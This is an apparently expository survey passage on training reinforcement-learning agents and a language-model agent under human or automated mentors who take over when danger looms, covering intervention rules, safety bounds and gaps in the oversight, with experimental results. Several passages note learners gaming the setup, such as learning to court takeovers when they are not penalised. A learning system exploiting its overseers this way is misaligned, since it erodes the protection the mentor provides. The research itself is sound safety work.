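A successor from 2023 has a simpler learning rule. During a takeover, *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) sets the value of the person's action to +1 and the value of the learner's rejected action to −1. The learner then passes these values back to earlier states by the usual Q-learning update, with every reward set to zero. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, an action that leads directly to a state whose best action is worth 1 gets a value of 0.99.

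Takeovers become rarer as the learner improves, so its memory fills up with records of its own driving. One learner kept forgetting how to pull away from a standstill, although the person had demonstrated it several times. The remedy was to take half of every training batch from takeovers. *Learning from Human Driving* (2026), which used the CARLA driving simulator, trained on about one sample with human intervention for every four without.

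Five students with driving licences and experience of video games took part, in sessions of at most an hour with at least three hours' rest between them. With keyboard control, the new method reached a success rate of 86%, and a single new run of HACO reached 14%. The participants found HACO the most stressful of four methods to supervise. It scored 2.3 out of 5, against 4.7 for the new method, where a higher score means less stress. HACO's learner picks its actions partly at random, which makes the car jitter. A single run can't separate the effects of the method, the keyboard and the person, but a fall from 83% to 14% suggests that these results depend heavily on details.

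The total number of crashes also needs some care. The table compares it with the length of training.

| Training | Steps | Crashes | Crashes per 1,000 steps | Success in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary algorithm (SAC) | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 2.8 | 82% |
| SAC with a limit on average crashes | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 1.8 | 73% |
| HACO, steering wheel | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 83% |
| HACO, keyboard | 40,000 | 130 | 3.3 | 14% |
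| Proxy Value Propagation, keyboard | 40,000 | 77 | 1.9 | 86% |
| A person driving alone | 30,000 | 39 | 1.3 | 97% |

Human mentors reduced the number of crashes by a factor of 20 or more in most of these comparisons, mainly because they made training much shorter. Per step, the reduction was less than threefold at best. This per-step comparison is slightly unfair to the mentors, because the ordinary algorithms had most of a million steps to improve, while the mentors supervised only agents early in training. Still, a person driving alone crashed about as often per step as HACO did under supervision. A person who crashes this often can't be assumed to be a safe mentor, although the count includes collisions with traffic cones, which would injure nobody.

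Peng and colleagues prove a bound that connects safety to the mentor's errors. Let κ be the probability that the learner does something bad at a given step and the mentor fails to step in, ε the probability that the mentor's own action is bad, and ψ the share of steps under the mentor's control. The average rate of bad actions is then at most

κ + εψ.

If κ and ε are both 0.001 and the person drives 37% of the time, as in the keyboard experiment, the bound is about 55 bad actions in 40,000 steps, with about 40 from misses and 15 from the mentor's own mistakes. As the learner does more of the driving, the term for the mentor's own mistakes shrinks, and safety depends almost entirely on the mentor still paying attention. The method assumes the mentor is attentive throughout, which is reasonable for a student in an hour-long session but much less so for a person who supervises a machine all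 day.

### Showing the mentor what comes next

A human mentor has to guess where the car is heading before deciding whether to take over. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the mentor sees the learner's predicted path for the next second, in red if it ends in a collision and in green if it is safe, and so can take over before the danger arises.

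The learner then no longer reaches the dangerous states, so it gets no corrections there. The method therefore assumes that the person would also have preferred the same correction at the next few predicted states. In the driving tests, applying the correction to four predicted states worked best. With more, the correction stops fitting the situation, since steering hard left may be correct at one moment but wrong half a second later.

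Five students took part after completing ten successful practice runs in a row. Training took 12 minutes and 10,000 steps, of which people drove 2,900. The learner succeeded in 76% of tests, compared with 46% for Proxy Value Propagation and 11% for HACO after the same number of steps. The display presumably helped, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the new learning rule.

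The main version predicts by running the simulator ahead, which is impossible on a real road. A simple physics model that treats all other traffic as stationary did nearly as well when a program acted as the mentor, with a success rate of 78% compared with 81%. On a real road, a display based on that model would show a green path until a pedestrian stepped into it.

A falling takeover rate can also be misleading. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) followed its simulator tests by training a real vehicle. The takeover rate fell until about step 50,000, then jumped when pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles entered the training. The earlier low rate had mostly reflected how easy the route was. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete a route without help.

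### Ordinary drivers and convenient mentors

Drivers on real roads take over less carefully than volunteers in a laboratory. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, collected 11,162 takeovers from production cars in three Chinese cities. Some drivers took over too late, and others took over when the car's plan was fine. About 36% of the raw takeovers concerned navigation, such as a missed turn, and 22% concerned obstacles.

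One method for training a self-driving car on drivers' takeovers creates copies of each correction that start half a second earlier, one second earlier and so on, and adds variations of the car's own plans. A scoring network ranks these candidates. The best one replaces the recorded path only in the six seconds before a takeover, and only if its score is clearly higher. In reconstructions of real scenes, the success rate rose from 70.9% to 81.6%, while simply imitating the drivers raised it to 75.3%. More than half of the gain therefore came from improving on the drivers' corrections instead of copying them. The model learned from stored recordings, so the experiment tested the quality of the corrections, not safety during learning.

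Few researchers have access to thousands of ordinary drivers, and some still do the supervising themselves. In *FailPoint-X* (2026), which studies takeovers of a simulated robot arm, one author controlled the arm for 14 hours and made all 2,823 attempts, knowing what the researchers hoped to find. An author knows which mistakes matter and has a strong reason to stay alert, so such a study probably shows human supervision close to its best.

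Many others replace the person with a program. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* did so because trials with people take a long time and their results vary widely. The substitution makes methods look better. Cai and colleagues tested seven interactive methods with both kinds of mentor, and all seven produced more successful learners with the program. HACO's success rate rose from 11% with people to 36% with the program, and Proxy Value Propagation's rose from 46% to 56%. Yet the program drove worse than the people did, reaching its destination 83% of the time compared with their 95%. Its advantage as a mentor may have been consistency, since it followed a fixed rule and took over whenever the predicted path contained a crash or the car was too slow.

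Such a program also has to learn to drive first. The one in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) needed 20 million steps in the simulator, about 670 times as many as HACO's learner needed with a human mentor.

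## Simulations with automated mentors of varying quality

Researchers can control an automated mentor's skill by choosing how long to train it. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, saved copies of a driving program at different stages of its training and used them as mentors of high, medium and low skill. The same comparison would be hard to run with human mentors because researchers can't set their skill in advance.

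A half-trained program drives badly all the time, though, while most people drive well but occasionally stop paying attention. These experiments therefore measure the effect of poor skill, not of lapses in attention.

### Advice on a budget

Early work on teaching reinforcement learners was mostly about saving the mentor's effort. The mentor in Clouse and Utgoff's 1992 work was a person. In 2013, Torrey and Taylor used a trained program as the mentor for another program, with a budget that limited how often the mentor could give advice.

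The simplest plan is to spend the whole budget at the start, but this wastes advice in states where every action leads to much the same result. Torrey and Taylor's "importance advising", as Xue and colleagues describe it, uses the range of the adviser's action values:

I(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a).

The adviser steps in only when I(s), the gap in value between the best and worst actions in state s, is above a threshold. In a corridor where the best action is worth 10 and the worst 9, advice can gain at most one point. Beside a cliff, where the best action is still worth 10 but the worst is worth −90, it can gain up to 100. An adviser that also sees the learner's intended action can save more of its advice budget by stepping in only when that action is a bad one.

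This rule directs advice toward dangerous states, but most of this work measured how fast the learner improved rather than how much harm it did while learning. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) finds the same emphasis in research on reusing driving policies in new tasks. Limiting how often the adviser can step in is also a bad fit for safety, because an adviser limited to 1,000 interventions can't stop all of 1,001 dangerous choices.

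### A mentor that can only reset the learner

A mentor doesn't need to know how to do the task. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020), the mentor can only move the learner out of danger. The paper compares it to a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The parent can keep the child upright with training wheels, or by running behind and catching the child. But a child who never gives up the training wheels won't learn to balance, so the parent has to decide when to change from one kind of help to another.

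Each kind of help has a set of trigger states. The set must contain every dangerous state and every state from which a single step can lead to danger. When the learner enters a trigger state, the mentor moves it to a safe one.

These sets also limit the risk after the mentor has left. Until the first rescue, an episode goes as it would have gone without a mentor. A learner on its own can reach danger only through a trigger state, so its chance of an accident is no higher than its chance of needing a rescue. If a policy needs 0.1 rescues per episode on average, it will have an accident in at most 10% of episodes when it runs alone.

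The main test was a 10 × 10 grid that represents a frozen lake. The learner had to reach a goal without falling into the water, but the ice was slippery, and one move in five went sideways. The learner could see the map but not the trigger states. The mentor had three resets to choose from:

- a soft reset, which moved the learner back one step when it came within one cell of the water;
- a wider soft reset, which did the same within two cells;
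- a hard reset, which sent the learner back to the start when it came within one cell.

The mentor's plan, or curriculum, consisted of a starting reset and up to two later changes. Each change happened when the learner's average reward was high enough and its rescues were rare enough. The mentor tried a curriculum on one learner for 110,000 steps, measured that learner's final performance, and used the result to pick a curriculum for the next. After 30 learners, Turchetta and colleagues selected the best curriculum and trained ten new learners with it.

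| Mentor | Success without the mentor | Falls per learner in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 3,076 |
| Hard reset only | 0% | 0 |
| Soft reset only | 85% | 0 |
| Wider soft reset only | 83% | 0 |
| Earlier curriculum method | 57% | 0 |
| Learned curriculum | 96% | 0 |

The zeros follow from how the researchers chose the trigger states, so the success column is more interesting. Hard resets alone sent the learner back to the start so often that it never found the goal. With only soft resets, it found the goal but got used to losing only one step for each mistake. The learned curriculum started with a soft reset and later switched to the hard one. The earlier curriculum method did worse because it had to test the resets again on every learner.

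Turchetta and colleagues also tested a simulated lunar lander, where the resets could not prevent every crash. Learners with the learned curriculum crashed an average of 1.7 times during training, compared with 1,251 times for learners without a mentor, and both groups then landed successfully about 89% of the time. The search for the curriculum used 140 learners. Learners given only one of the two resets crashed between one and four times each, so the search probably caused a few hundred crashes in total, fewer than training a single learner without a mentor. The curriculum also worked for learners with noisy sensors and for those with a smaller neural network.

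To reset the lander, the mentor stopped it in mid-flight and moved it to a safer position, which is much easier in a simulator than in reality. Turchetta and colleagues cite stall prevention in aircraft as a real system that gives nearly complete protection, but many machines have no comparable system.

### Taking over when the mentor disagrees

Most automated mentors can do the task themselves and take over when the learner seems about to go wrong. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, use disagreement with the mentor as the sign of danger. Their method, EGPO, allows the learner's action if the mentor would have chosen it with probability at least η. Otherwise the mentor acts.

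This test is very strong when there are only a few possible actions. If the mentor's chance of an unsafe action is at most 0.1% in every state and η is 5%, no unsafe action can pass, because a mentor that took it 5% of the time would be unsafe at least 5% of the time. The test is weaker for continuous actions such as steering angles, because every angle in a dangerous range can pass even if the range is so narrow that the mentor hardly ever picks from it.

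Peng and colleagues prove that the expected number of failures during training, with later failures discounted, is at most

ε/(1 − γ) · (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)),

where ε is the mentor's chance of an unsafe action at each step and K measures how wide a range of actions can pass the test. With γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the expression in brackets is 120. Keeping the bound below 0.01 then takes a mentor that makes an unsafe choice less than once in about 1.2 million steps. As in Kosoy's theorem, the mentor has to be this reliable in every state, including the awkward ones that the learner creates.

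EGPO did much better in practice than the bound suggests. Peng and colleagues tested it in MetaDrive, a simulator later used for experiments with human drivers. The mentor was a program that reached its destination in 86% of test drives. After 200,000 steps, or about 11 hours of driving, the learner driving without the mentor reached its destination in 85%. The learner had almost no crashes during training. In tests it crashed 0.56 times per drive, while the mentor crashed 1.26 times. When Peng and colleagues replaced the probability test with a rule based on the distance to other cars and the edge of the road, the success rate fell to 57%.

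Peng and colleagues then tried mentors with success rates of 60% and 30%. The weaker the mentor, the more the learner crashed during training and the less reward it earned afterwards. They suspect that a half-trained mentor takes over chaotically, making it hard for the learner to work out what it did wrong.

EGPO also needs a penalty for takeovers, which grows when the number per episode exceeds a set limit. Without the penalty, its learner came to rely on takeovers, as HACO's learner later did, and never completed a test drive alone.

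### Taking over when the mentor expects a loss

Disagreement can also mean that the learner's action is better than the mentor's. Xue and colleagues give the example of a car stuck behind a slow vehicle, where a cautious mentor stays behind and the learner tries to overtake. Under EGPO's rule the mentor takes over every time, so the learner never gets to test whether overtaking works.

Their own method, TS2C, compares expected rewards instead. The mentor takes over if

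V(s) − Q(s, a) > d,

where V(s) is what the mentor expects to earn from the current state, Q(s, a) is what it expects to earn if the learner's action comes first, and d is a threshold. Suppose following the slow car is worth 50. If overtaking is worth 60, it goes ahead. If the learner swerves toward a barrier and the mentor could then expect only 5, the mentor takes over. Both values assume that the mentor drives from the next step on, so the rule allows a risky move as long as the mentor could still recover from it.

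The program estimates these values with ten neural networks. When their estimates differ widely, the situation is probably unfamiliar, and the mentor takes over regardless of the average estimate.

Learners trained with EGPO or importance advising did clearly worse under the medium and low mentors. Learners trained with TS2C reached about the same performance within 200,000 steps under all three mentors and earned more reward than the weaker mentors did. They also did less damage during training than learners using the other two methods. Xue and colleagues chose TS2C's thresholds so that the mentor was in control less than 5% of the time on average, while EGPO's mentor stayed heavily involved.

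EGPO was best at balancing a simulated pendulum, where the best action is usually close to the mentor's. It did badly in walking and hopping tasks, where the two actions are further apart. It also did badly with a driving mentor whose choices were less random, because such a mentor, even if it drives well, gives a low probability to almost everything the learner might do instead.

Under TS2C, a very poor mentor doesn't hold the learner back, but it doesn't protect the learner much either. A mentor that usually crashes has a low expected reward from any state. If its expected reward is 6 points from the current state and 5 after the learner's action, the difference of 1 is below the threshold of 1.2 that Xue and colleagues used. The mentor then lets the action go ahead even if a crash is likely, because the mentor would probably crash anyway.

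The safety theorem has the same weakness. Let C be the expected harm during training, J the expected reward, β the mentor's share of control (weighted by how much the two disagree), and w the weight of harm relative to reward. Then

C(together) ≤ C(mentor) + (1 − β)d/(w(1 − γ)) + [J(together) − J(mentor)]/w.

The first term is the harm the mentor would do alone, so the guarantee depends on the mentor's quality, although the paper's abstract suggests otherwise. With d = 1.2, γ = 0.99 and w = 10, the second term allows up to 12 further crashes. The third term grows as the learner outperforms the mentor. A larger w reduces the last two terms but does not change the first.

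Before the learner starts, the mentor drives alone for 50,000 warm-up steps, with random noise added to its actions so that the program can learn the values of actions the mentor wouldn't normally take. Nothing supervises the mentor during this period, which would be a serious problem with a weak mentor and a real car.

### Falling back on a safe policy

The weak mentors in these driving experiments were both unskilled and unsafe. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, January 2026) instead proposes a method for learning from a cautious mentor that earns little reward. This mentor is a deliberately conservative "prior policy" that comes from an imperfect simulator or stored data.

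The method, called SOOPER, sets a budget for harm in each episode. Before each action, it adds the harm so far to the harm it expects if the learner takes that action and the prior policy is in control afterwards. If the total is below the budget, the learner acts. Otherwise, the prior policy acts. For example, with a budget of 25 units and 10 already used, the learner can take an action if the expected harm is 12 units, but the prior policy acts instead if it is 18.

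SOOPER deliberately makes these estimates pessimistic. It uses several neural networks to predict what will happen next, and adds a penalty to the expected harm wherever their predictions differ. Unfamiliar situations therefore get high harm estimates, and the prior policy handles them. As the networks are trained on more data, the penalty shrinks and the learner chooses its own actions more often.

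The learner trains inside this learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the prior policy would have taken over. The learner then receives an estimate, again pessimistic, of the reward the prior policy would earn from that point. If that estimate is 40, the learner should look for a route that earns more than 40 without exceeding the budget. This is more sensible than a fixed penalty, because a takeover reduces the learner's reward by exactly the amount by which the prior policy is worse than the alternative. A bonus for visiting poorly understood states encourages the learner to gather data that will reduce the surcharge.

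Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected harm stays within the budget in every episode and the learner's average shortfall against the best safe policy tends to zero. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, prediction ranges that contain the true values, and a prior policy that meets the budget under every model consistent with the initial data. Because the budget limits average harm, it can still allow an occasional disaster.

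In five simulated tasks, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout training and performed at least as well as any other method that did. In a navigation task, Wendl and colleagues started from three prior policies with different levels of caution and performance. All three learners ended up near the best achievable reward without exceeding the limit. This is good evidence that a safe but mediocre mentor is enough. The experiment did not include an unsafe mentor, and neither the theorem nor the results show that training would be safe with one.

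A mentor's skill still affected the speed of learning. In another navigation task, a hand-written mentor that simply braked kept the learner within the limit, but the learner improved more slowly than one whose prior policy had some skill at the task. On a small remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and stayed within the limit. The measure of harm depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle bump counted as little harm.

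### A teacher for a language-model agent

Some learners are now language models that act over several turns, reading the result of each action before writing the next. *UOPD* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) applied a form of takeover to such agents, with a large language model as the mentor and a smaller one as the learner.

At each turn, the smaller model proposes an action, and UOPD computes an uncertainty score from the larger model's confidence in that action. If the target is to replace 10% of actions, UOPD replaces an action when its score is in the top 10% of recent scores. The larger model writes the replacement, which the program carries out, and the smaller model learns to imitate it. On other turns, the smaller model learns from the probability that the larger model assigns to the smaller model's action.

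Replacing an action helped much more at a low-confidence turn than at a random one. In a controlled test on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, the smaller model completed about 14% of tasks alone. Replacing one action at a random turn raised this to 16%, and replacing one at a low-confidence turn raised it to 26%. The model's weights did not change during the test, so the gain came entirely from continuing after a better action. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, training with UOPD improved the score by up to 15.8% relative to ordinary training on the larger model's feedback.

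Zhang and colleagues also prove that the average gain per episode equals the sum of how much better each replacement was than the original action. If there are three replacements per episode and each is better by 0.1 on average, the gain is 0.3. If the larger model's replacements are worse than the original actions on average, the result is a loss.

These tests measure task success and contain no catastrophes, so they don't show how well a language model would work as a safety mentor. That depends on how often it misses a dangerous action and how often it blocks a harmless one. UOPD's rule would also need to change, because it replaces roughly a fixed share of actions, however many are dangerous. If an agent with access to a company's files proposed a destructive action on 10% of turns and the target rate was 5%, about half or more of those actions would go ahead. Low confidence is also an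 imperfect sign of danger, since the larger model could be quite confident in a command that deletes the wrong folder.

### Withdrawing the mentor

An automated mentor can remain available indefinitely, but a learner that relies on it too much may never learn to act alone. UOPD reduces the replacement rate on a fixed schedule. If the rate starts at 30% and falls to 5% over 100 training batches, it will be 17.5% after 50 batches, whether or not the learner has improved. A fixed schedule is reasonable for shopping tasks but hard to justify where mistakes are dangerous.

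Huang and colleagues (June 2026) withdraw the mentor according to the learner's recent record. Their learner changes lanes on a simulated highway, and they measure danger by the gap to nearby vehicles. A gap of 1.2 seconds or more has a cost of zero. At 20 metres per second, that is 24 metres, and a gap of 12 metres has a cost of 0.5. Once a step's cost exceeds a threshold, the mentor drives for the rest of the episode.

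The threshold changes after each round of training:

new threshold = old threshold + 0.5 × (target rate − recent takeover rate).

A target of 5% mentor control worked best in the tests. If the mentor has recently been in control for 25% of steps, the threshold falls by 0.1 and the mentor steps in sooner. If its share has been 1%, the threshold rises by 0.02. One drawback is that a higher threshold makes takeovers rarer, which raises the threshold again. Once takeovers fall below the target, the mentor can gradually stop intervening even if the learner has stopped getting safer.

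The mentor in these tests was safe but slow. In medium traffic, it crashed in 1% of episodes and earned 30 points. An untrained learner crashed in 75% and earned 16, while the trained learner crashed in 1% and earned 47. With a fixed takeover rule instead of the changing threshold, the trained learner crashed in 6% of episodes. In traffic recorded on an American highway and replayed in the simulator, the full method's crash rate was 9%, compared with 11% for EGPO. The replayed cars could not react to the learner, so some of these crashes might not happen on a real road.

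Huang and colleagues don't claim a formal safety guarantee, and their takeover rule would make one difficult. The mentor reacts only after a dangerous step, so it can't prevent a crash that comes without an earlier warning. Their cost function also measures only distance along the road, so it may give no warning of a collision from the side.

The methods differ both in what reduces the mentor's role and in how much harm they leave during training.

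| Method | What reduces the mentor's role | Harm left during training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned resets (Turchetta and colleagues) | High reward and few rescues; the mentor leaves when training ends | No falls on the frozen lake, 1.7 crashes per lunar lander |
| EGPO (Peng and colleagues) | The learner's actions become more like the mentor's | Almost no crashes with a good mentor, more with a poor one |
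| TS2C (Xue and colleagues) | The learner's actions are worth nearly as much as the mentor's | Less than with EGPO, but any harm during the mentor's warm-up comes on top |
| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | Predictions become more certain | Average harm within a budget |
| Changing threshold (Huang and colleagues) | Takeovers fall below a target rate | At least one dangerous step before each takeover |
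| UOPD (Zhang and colleagues) | A fixed schedule | Not measured |

Removing the mentor increased harm, as removing a shield did in the grid worlds. The lunar landers that trained with the learned curriculum crashed fewer than two times each in at least 3,000 training episodes, but they crashed in about 10% of episodes when they flew without the mentor. Learners that had trained without a mentor crashed slightly less often, in about 8% of episodes, so the resets had protected the landers during training without making them fly more safely afterward.

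SOOPER avoids this problem by never removing its mentor, a prior policy. The prior policy acts less and less often, but it remains available for any situation where the learned model's predictions are uncertain. Keeping it available takes little effort because it is a program.

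## Trials on physical robots

On a physical robot, the mentor is usually a person again. Running a robot arm for 20 million steps is impractical, and a hard collision may break the arm or the part in its gripper. In most recent trials, therefore, an arm working at a table learns one task in an hour or two.

In a typical session, the arm must push a memory card into its slot. It uses camera images and force readings to choose ten small movements a second. A person watches with one hand on a SpaceMouse, a knob that steers the arm. When the person moves the knob, their action replaces the robot's until they let go. An attempt lasts ten seconds at most, and then a script moves the arm to a new starting position. Meanwhile, a second program trains the policy on the robot's steps and the person's, and regularly sends the arm an updated version.

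### Learning by imitation alone

This arrangement comes from *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), an imitation method that uses no reward. In DAgger, an older imitation method, a weighted coin toss at each step decides whether the expert's action or the learner's runs. A person steering this way feels the machine respond late and may overcorrect. *HG-DAgger* instead gives the person full control from the start of a takeover until they hand it back. The learner then trains to imitate both its earlier demonstrations and the person's actions during takeovers.

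Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car with virtual obstacles. One driver could see the simulated parked cars and took over when necessary, while a separate safety driver watched the real road. Afterwards, each trained policy drove for roughly a kilometre. The HG-DAgger policy never hit a virtual car or left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and a policy trained only on the initial demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that results from so little driving have limited statistical significance. A policy that averaged three collisions per kilometre would still have about a 5% chance of completing one kilometre without any.

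They also say that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognize and react to danger. The method also can't detect a poor correction, because its learner only imitates.

### HIL-SERL

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, which keeps the takeovers but adds a reward, so the learner can improve on what the person does. For most tasks, training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations. A classifier gives a reward only when the camera images show that the task is complete.

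The program keeps two stores of data. The first starts with the demonstrations, and the person's corrections are added during training. The second collects everything that happens during training, including both the corrections and the robot's own steps. Each training batch takes half its data from each store. If the first holds 2,000 steps and the second 32,000, a demonstrated step appears in training 16 times as often as one of the robot's own. Training therefore keeps including successful behavior even when the robot rarely succeeds alone.

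Luo and colleagues advise against having a person repeatedly take over for long stretches and finish the task. The learner would then overestimate the value of its own actions, because the person's success would also raise the value it assigns to the mistakes that came before.

They trained twelve policies. Most rows below compare a policy with one trained by HG-DAgger, using the same number of attempts and a similar number of takeovers. For the Jenga task, in which the robot uses a whip to knock one block out of a tower, the comparison is with plain imitation of 50 demonstrations.

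| Task | Hours of training | Success by imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 100% |
| Cable into clip | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Car dashboard, two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Timing belt, two arms | 6 | 2% | 100% |
| Jenga block | 1.25 | 8% | 100% |

All twelve policies succeeded in 100 out of 100 tests, and on average they worked 1.8 times as fast as the imitators. Corrections mattered greatly for some tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the same algorithm had a success rate of 48% on the memory card and 0% on the dashboard, but still 100% at flipping an object in a pan.

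Nobody corrected the robot during training on the Jenga task, because stepping in during a whip stroke is impractical. Learning without corrections is impressive, but the human mentor therefore offered no protection in one of the fastest tasks.

### Inconsistent corrections

HIL-SERL treats all corrections alike, though it doesn't assume they are optimal. People are inconsistent about when they take over and what they do next. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, measured the inconsistency in timing by having two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one of them, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, long enough for an arm moving at 10 cm per second to travel 33 cm.

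A method such as RLIF, which penalizes the step just before a takeover, may punish a harmless action and miss the mistake that led to the takeover. GAINS predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of one average. The robot considers several actions and picks the one with the highest average return after excluding the most favorable predicted returns. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS exceeded 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes.

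The corrections also vary. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) had a person repeatedly hang a Chinese knot, a decorative cord, on a hook. The person picked up the knot with similar movements each time, but their movements near the small hook varied widely. The paper's method, SiLRI, uses this difference to set how closely the robot should imitate the person in each state.

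### The SiLRI constraint

SiLRI fits a bell-shaped distribution to the person's demonstrations and corrections. For each state s, this gives an average human action β(s) and a standard deviation σ(s), which is small where the person acts consistently. The robot maximizes its reward subject to

‖π(s) − β(s)‖ ≤ κσ(s) in every state,

where π(s) is the robot's action and κ sets how strict the limit is. The robot has to stay close to the person where the person is consistent and can follow its own estimate of reward elsewhere.

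The program uses a slightly different version, in which the squared distance should not exceed 6σ(s) + 0.1. Each part of an action ranges from −1 to 1. The robot's action may be up to 0.47 away from the person's average action if σ is 0.02, and up to 1.38 away if σ is 0.3. The extra 0.1 allows some freedom even where the person always does the same thing.

A separate network enforces the limit by learning a weight λ(s) for each state. The policy minimizes

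[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s)‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (1 + λ(s)).

The weight on imitation, λ, rises where the robot breaks the limit and falls where it doesn't. At λ = 1, reward and imitation count equally. When the robot learned to open a cabinet, the average λ rose above 1 early in training and later settled near 0.3, which gives imitation about 23% of the total weight. The limit only influences what the robot learns, so nothing stops the robot from exceeding it during an attempt.

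People can also make the same mistake consistently. A person who always approaches a socket at the same bad angle has a small σ, so SiLRI would hold the robot close to that mistake. People tend to vary most in precise work, so the robot gets the most freedom where a small error may matter most.

### SiLRI's results

Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI with two types of robot arm on eight tasks: placing bread, picking up a spoon, folding a rag, opening a cabinet, closing a trash bin, pushing a T-shaped block, hanging a knot and inserting a USB plug. Training took 40 to 65 minutes per task. They report that SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed, saving 18 minutes. On the cabinet task, SiLRI reached about 90% success after 15 minutes, and HIL-SERL took about 20 minutes longer.

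HG-DAgger did better than expected in the first ten minutes but didn't keep improving. On the knot-hanging task, its success rate fell to 40% as the person added more poor corrections, while SiLRI's was 100% after an hour. HIL-SERL never learned to hang the knot without human help.

The final tests had 15 attempts per task. In a second round, someone moved the object while the robot was working.

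| Task | HG-DAgger | HG-DAgger, disturbed | HIL-SERL | HIL-SERL, disturbed | SiLRI | SiLRI, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trash bin | 93% | 7% | 93% | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| T-shaped block | 53% | 27% | 27% | 20% | 67% | 47% |
| Chinese knot | 53% | 27% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 53% |
| Spoon | 87% | 27% | 47% | 27% | 87% | 80% |

A robot that succeeds in all 15 attempts could still have a failure rate of about 18%. But the fall from 93% to 7% on the trash bin is too large to be chance, and suggests that the imitator had learned a narrow set of movements. SiLRI's failures with the disturbed knot came mainly from the gripper not closing, and the gripper was the only part of SiLRI that learned by imitation alone.

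Zhao and colleagues also compared two operators on the T-shaped block. The skilled operator finished the task in 99 steps and the unskilled one in 125. Late in training, SiLRI averaged around 74% across the two operators, while HG-DAgger averaged 63% with a wider spread. Two training runs per method are too few to separate the effect of the operator's skill from chance.

### The same methods in another laboratory

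Another group obtained very different results. In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their own method against public versions of the other three on five tasks, giving every method the same 20 demonstrations.

| Method | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 0% | 17% |
| SiLRI | 0% | 55% |
| HG-DAgger | 5% | 87% |
| ReF-HIL | 92% | 100% |

Both groups used a T-shaped block. SiLRI scored 67% against HG-DAgger's 53% in its developers' laboratory, but 55% against 87% in the other. HIL-SERL, which had succeeded in all its original trials, scored lowest in both laboratories.

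The size of the workspace is probably part of the reason. The HIL-SERL trials varied the starting position by a few centimetres, while Zhao and colleagues moved objects by up to 30 cm and did not restrict their rotation. Differences in the operator, the length of training and the care each group took with its own method could also matter. I trust any ranking of these systems less than the general finding that reward helps a robot overcome poor corrections.

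### Corrections as hints for exploration

*Q-OIL*'s study of eight people gives another reason not to imitate every correction. In 30.1% of takeovers, the simulated robot ended up further from completing its task than when the person took over.

Q-OIL gives the learner a small bonus for actions that a person took, so that it explores near them. If the learner passed this bonus back to earlier actions, the robot would learn to get into trouble in order to get help, much as HACO's learner drove toward the edge of the road when takeovers were not penalized. Suppose γ is 0.9, the bonus is 0.1, and the state after the person's action is worth 0.5. The person's action is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The mistake that caused the takeover would be worth 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495, compared with 0.405 without the bonus.

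Q-OIL keeps two estimates of value, the first of which counts only the task reward. The second adds a bonus for the person's action but uses the first estimate for the value of all later steps, so the bonus never affects the value of earlier steps. Takeovers become rarer as the robot improves, so the bonus's influence fades without a preset schedule. The policy also learns to imitate the person's corrections, but with a weight of only about 0.1.

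Q-OIL trained a real robot arm, supervised by one person, to put a pen in a bowl, unbutton a shirt and insert a peg. Its success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the other methods, and it required almost 30% less human effort. In two further tasks, Q-OIL adjusted a large pretrained model that controlled two arms. With Q-OIL, the arms put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, while a method that combined imitation and reward never succeeded. They poured coffee beans from a test tube in seven of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the other method, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

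The finding that people step in when progress stalls is less reassuring for safety. A supervisor who watches mainly for delays may not step in when a robot is moving quickly toward its goal and is about to hit it too hard.

### Robots that ask for help

A robot that could recognize when it needs help would depend less on a person's attention. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) proposed PAINT, an algorithm that learns which states are irreversible, tries to avoid them, and asks for help when it judges that it is in one. A state is irreversible in this sense if the robot can't get out of it alone, as when an object has rolled out of reach. This is milder than a catastrophe because a person can still fix it.

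PAINT needs thousands of labels marking states as reversible or irreversible. If irreversible states first appear late in training, the classifier may misclassify them as reversible, which delays the next request for help. Xie and colleagues left tests on real robots to future work.

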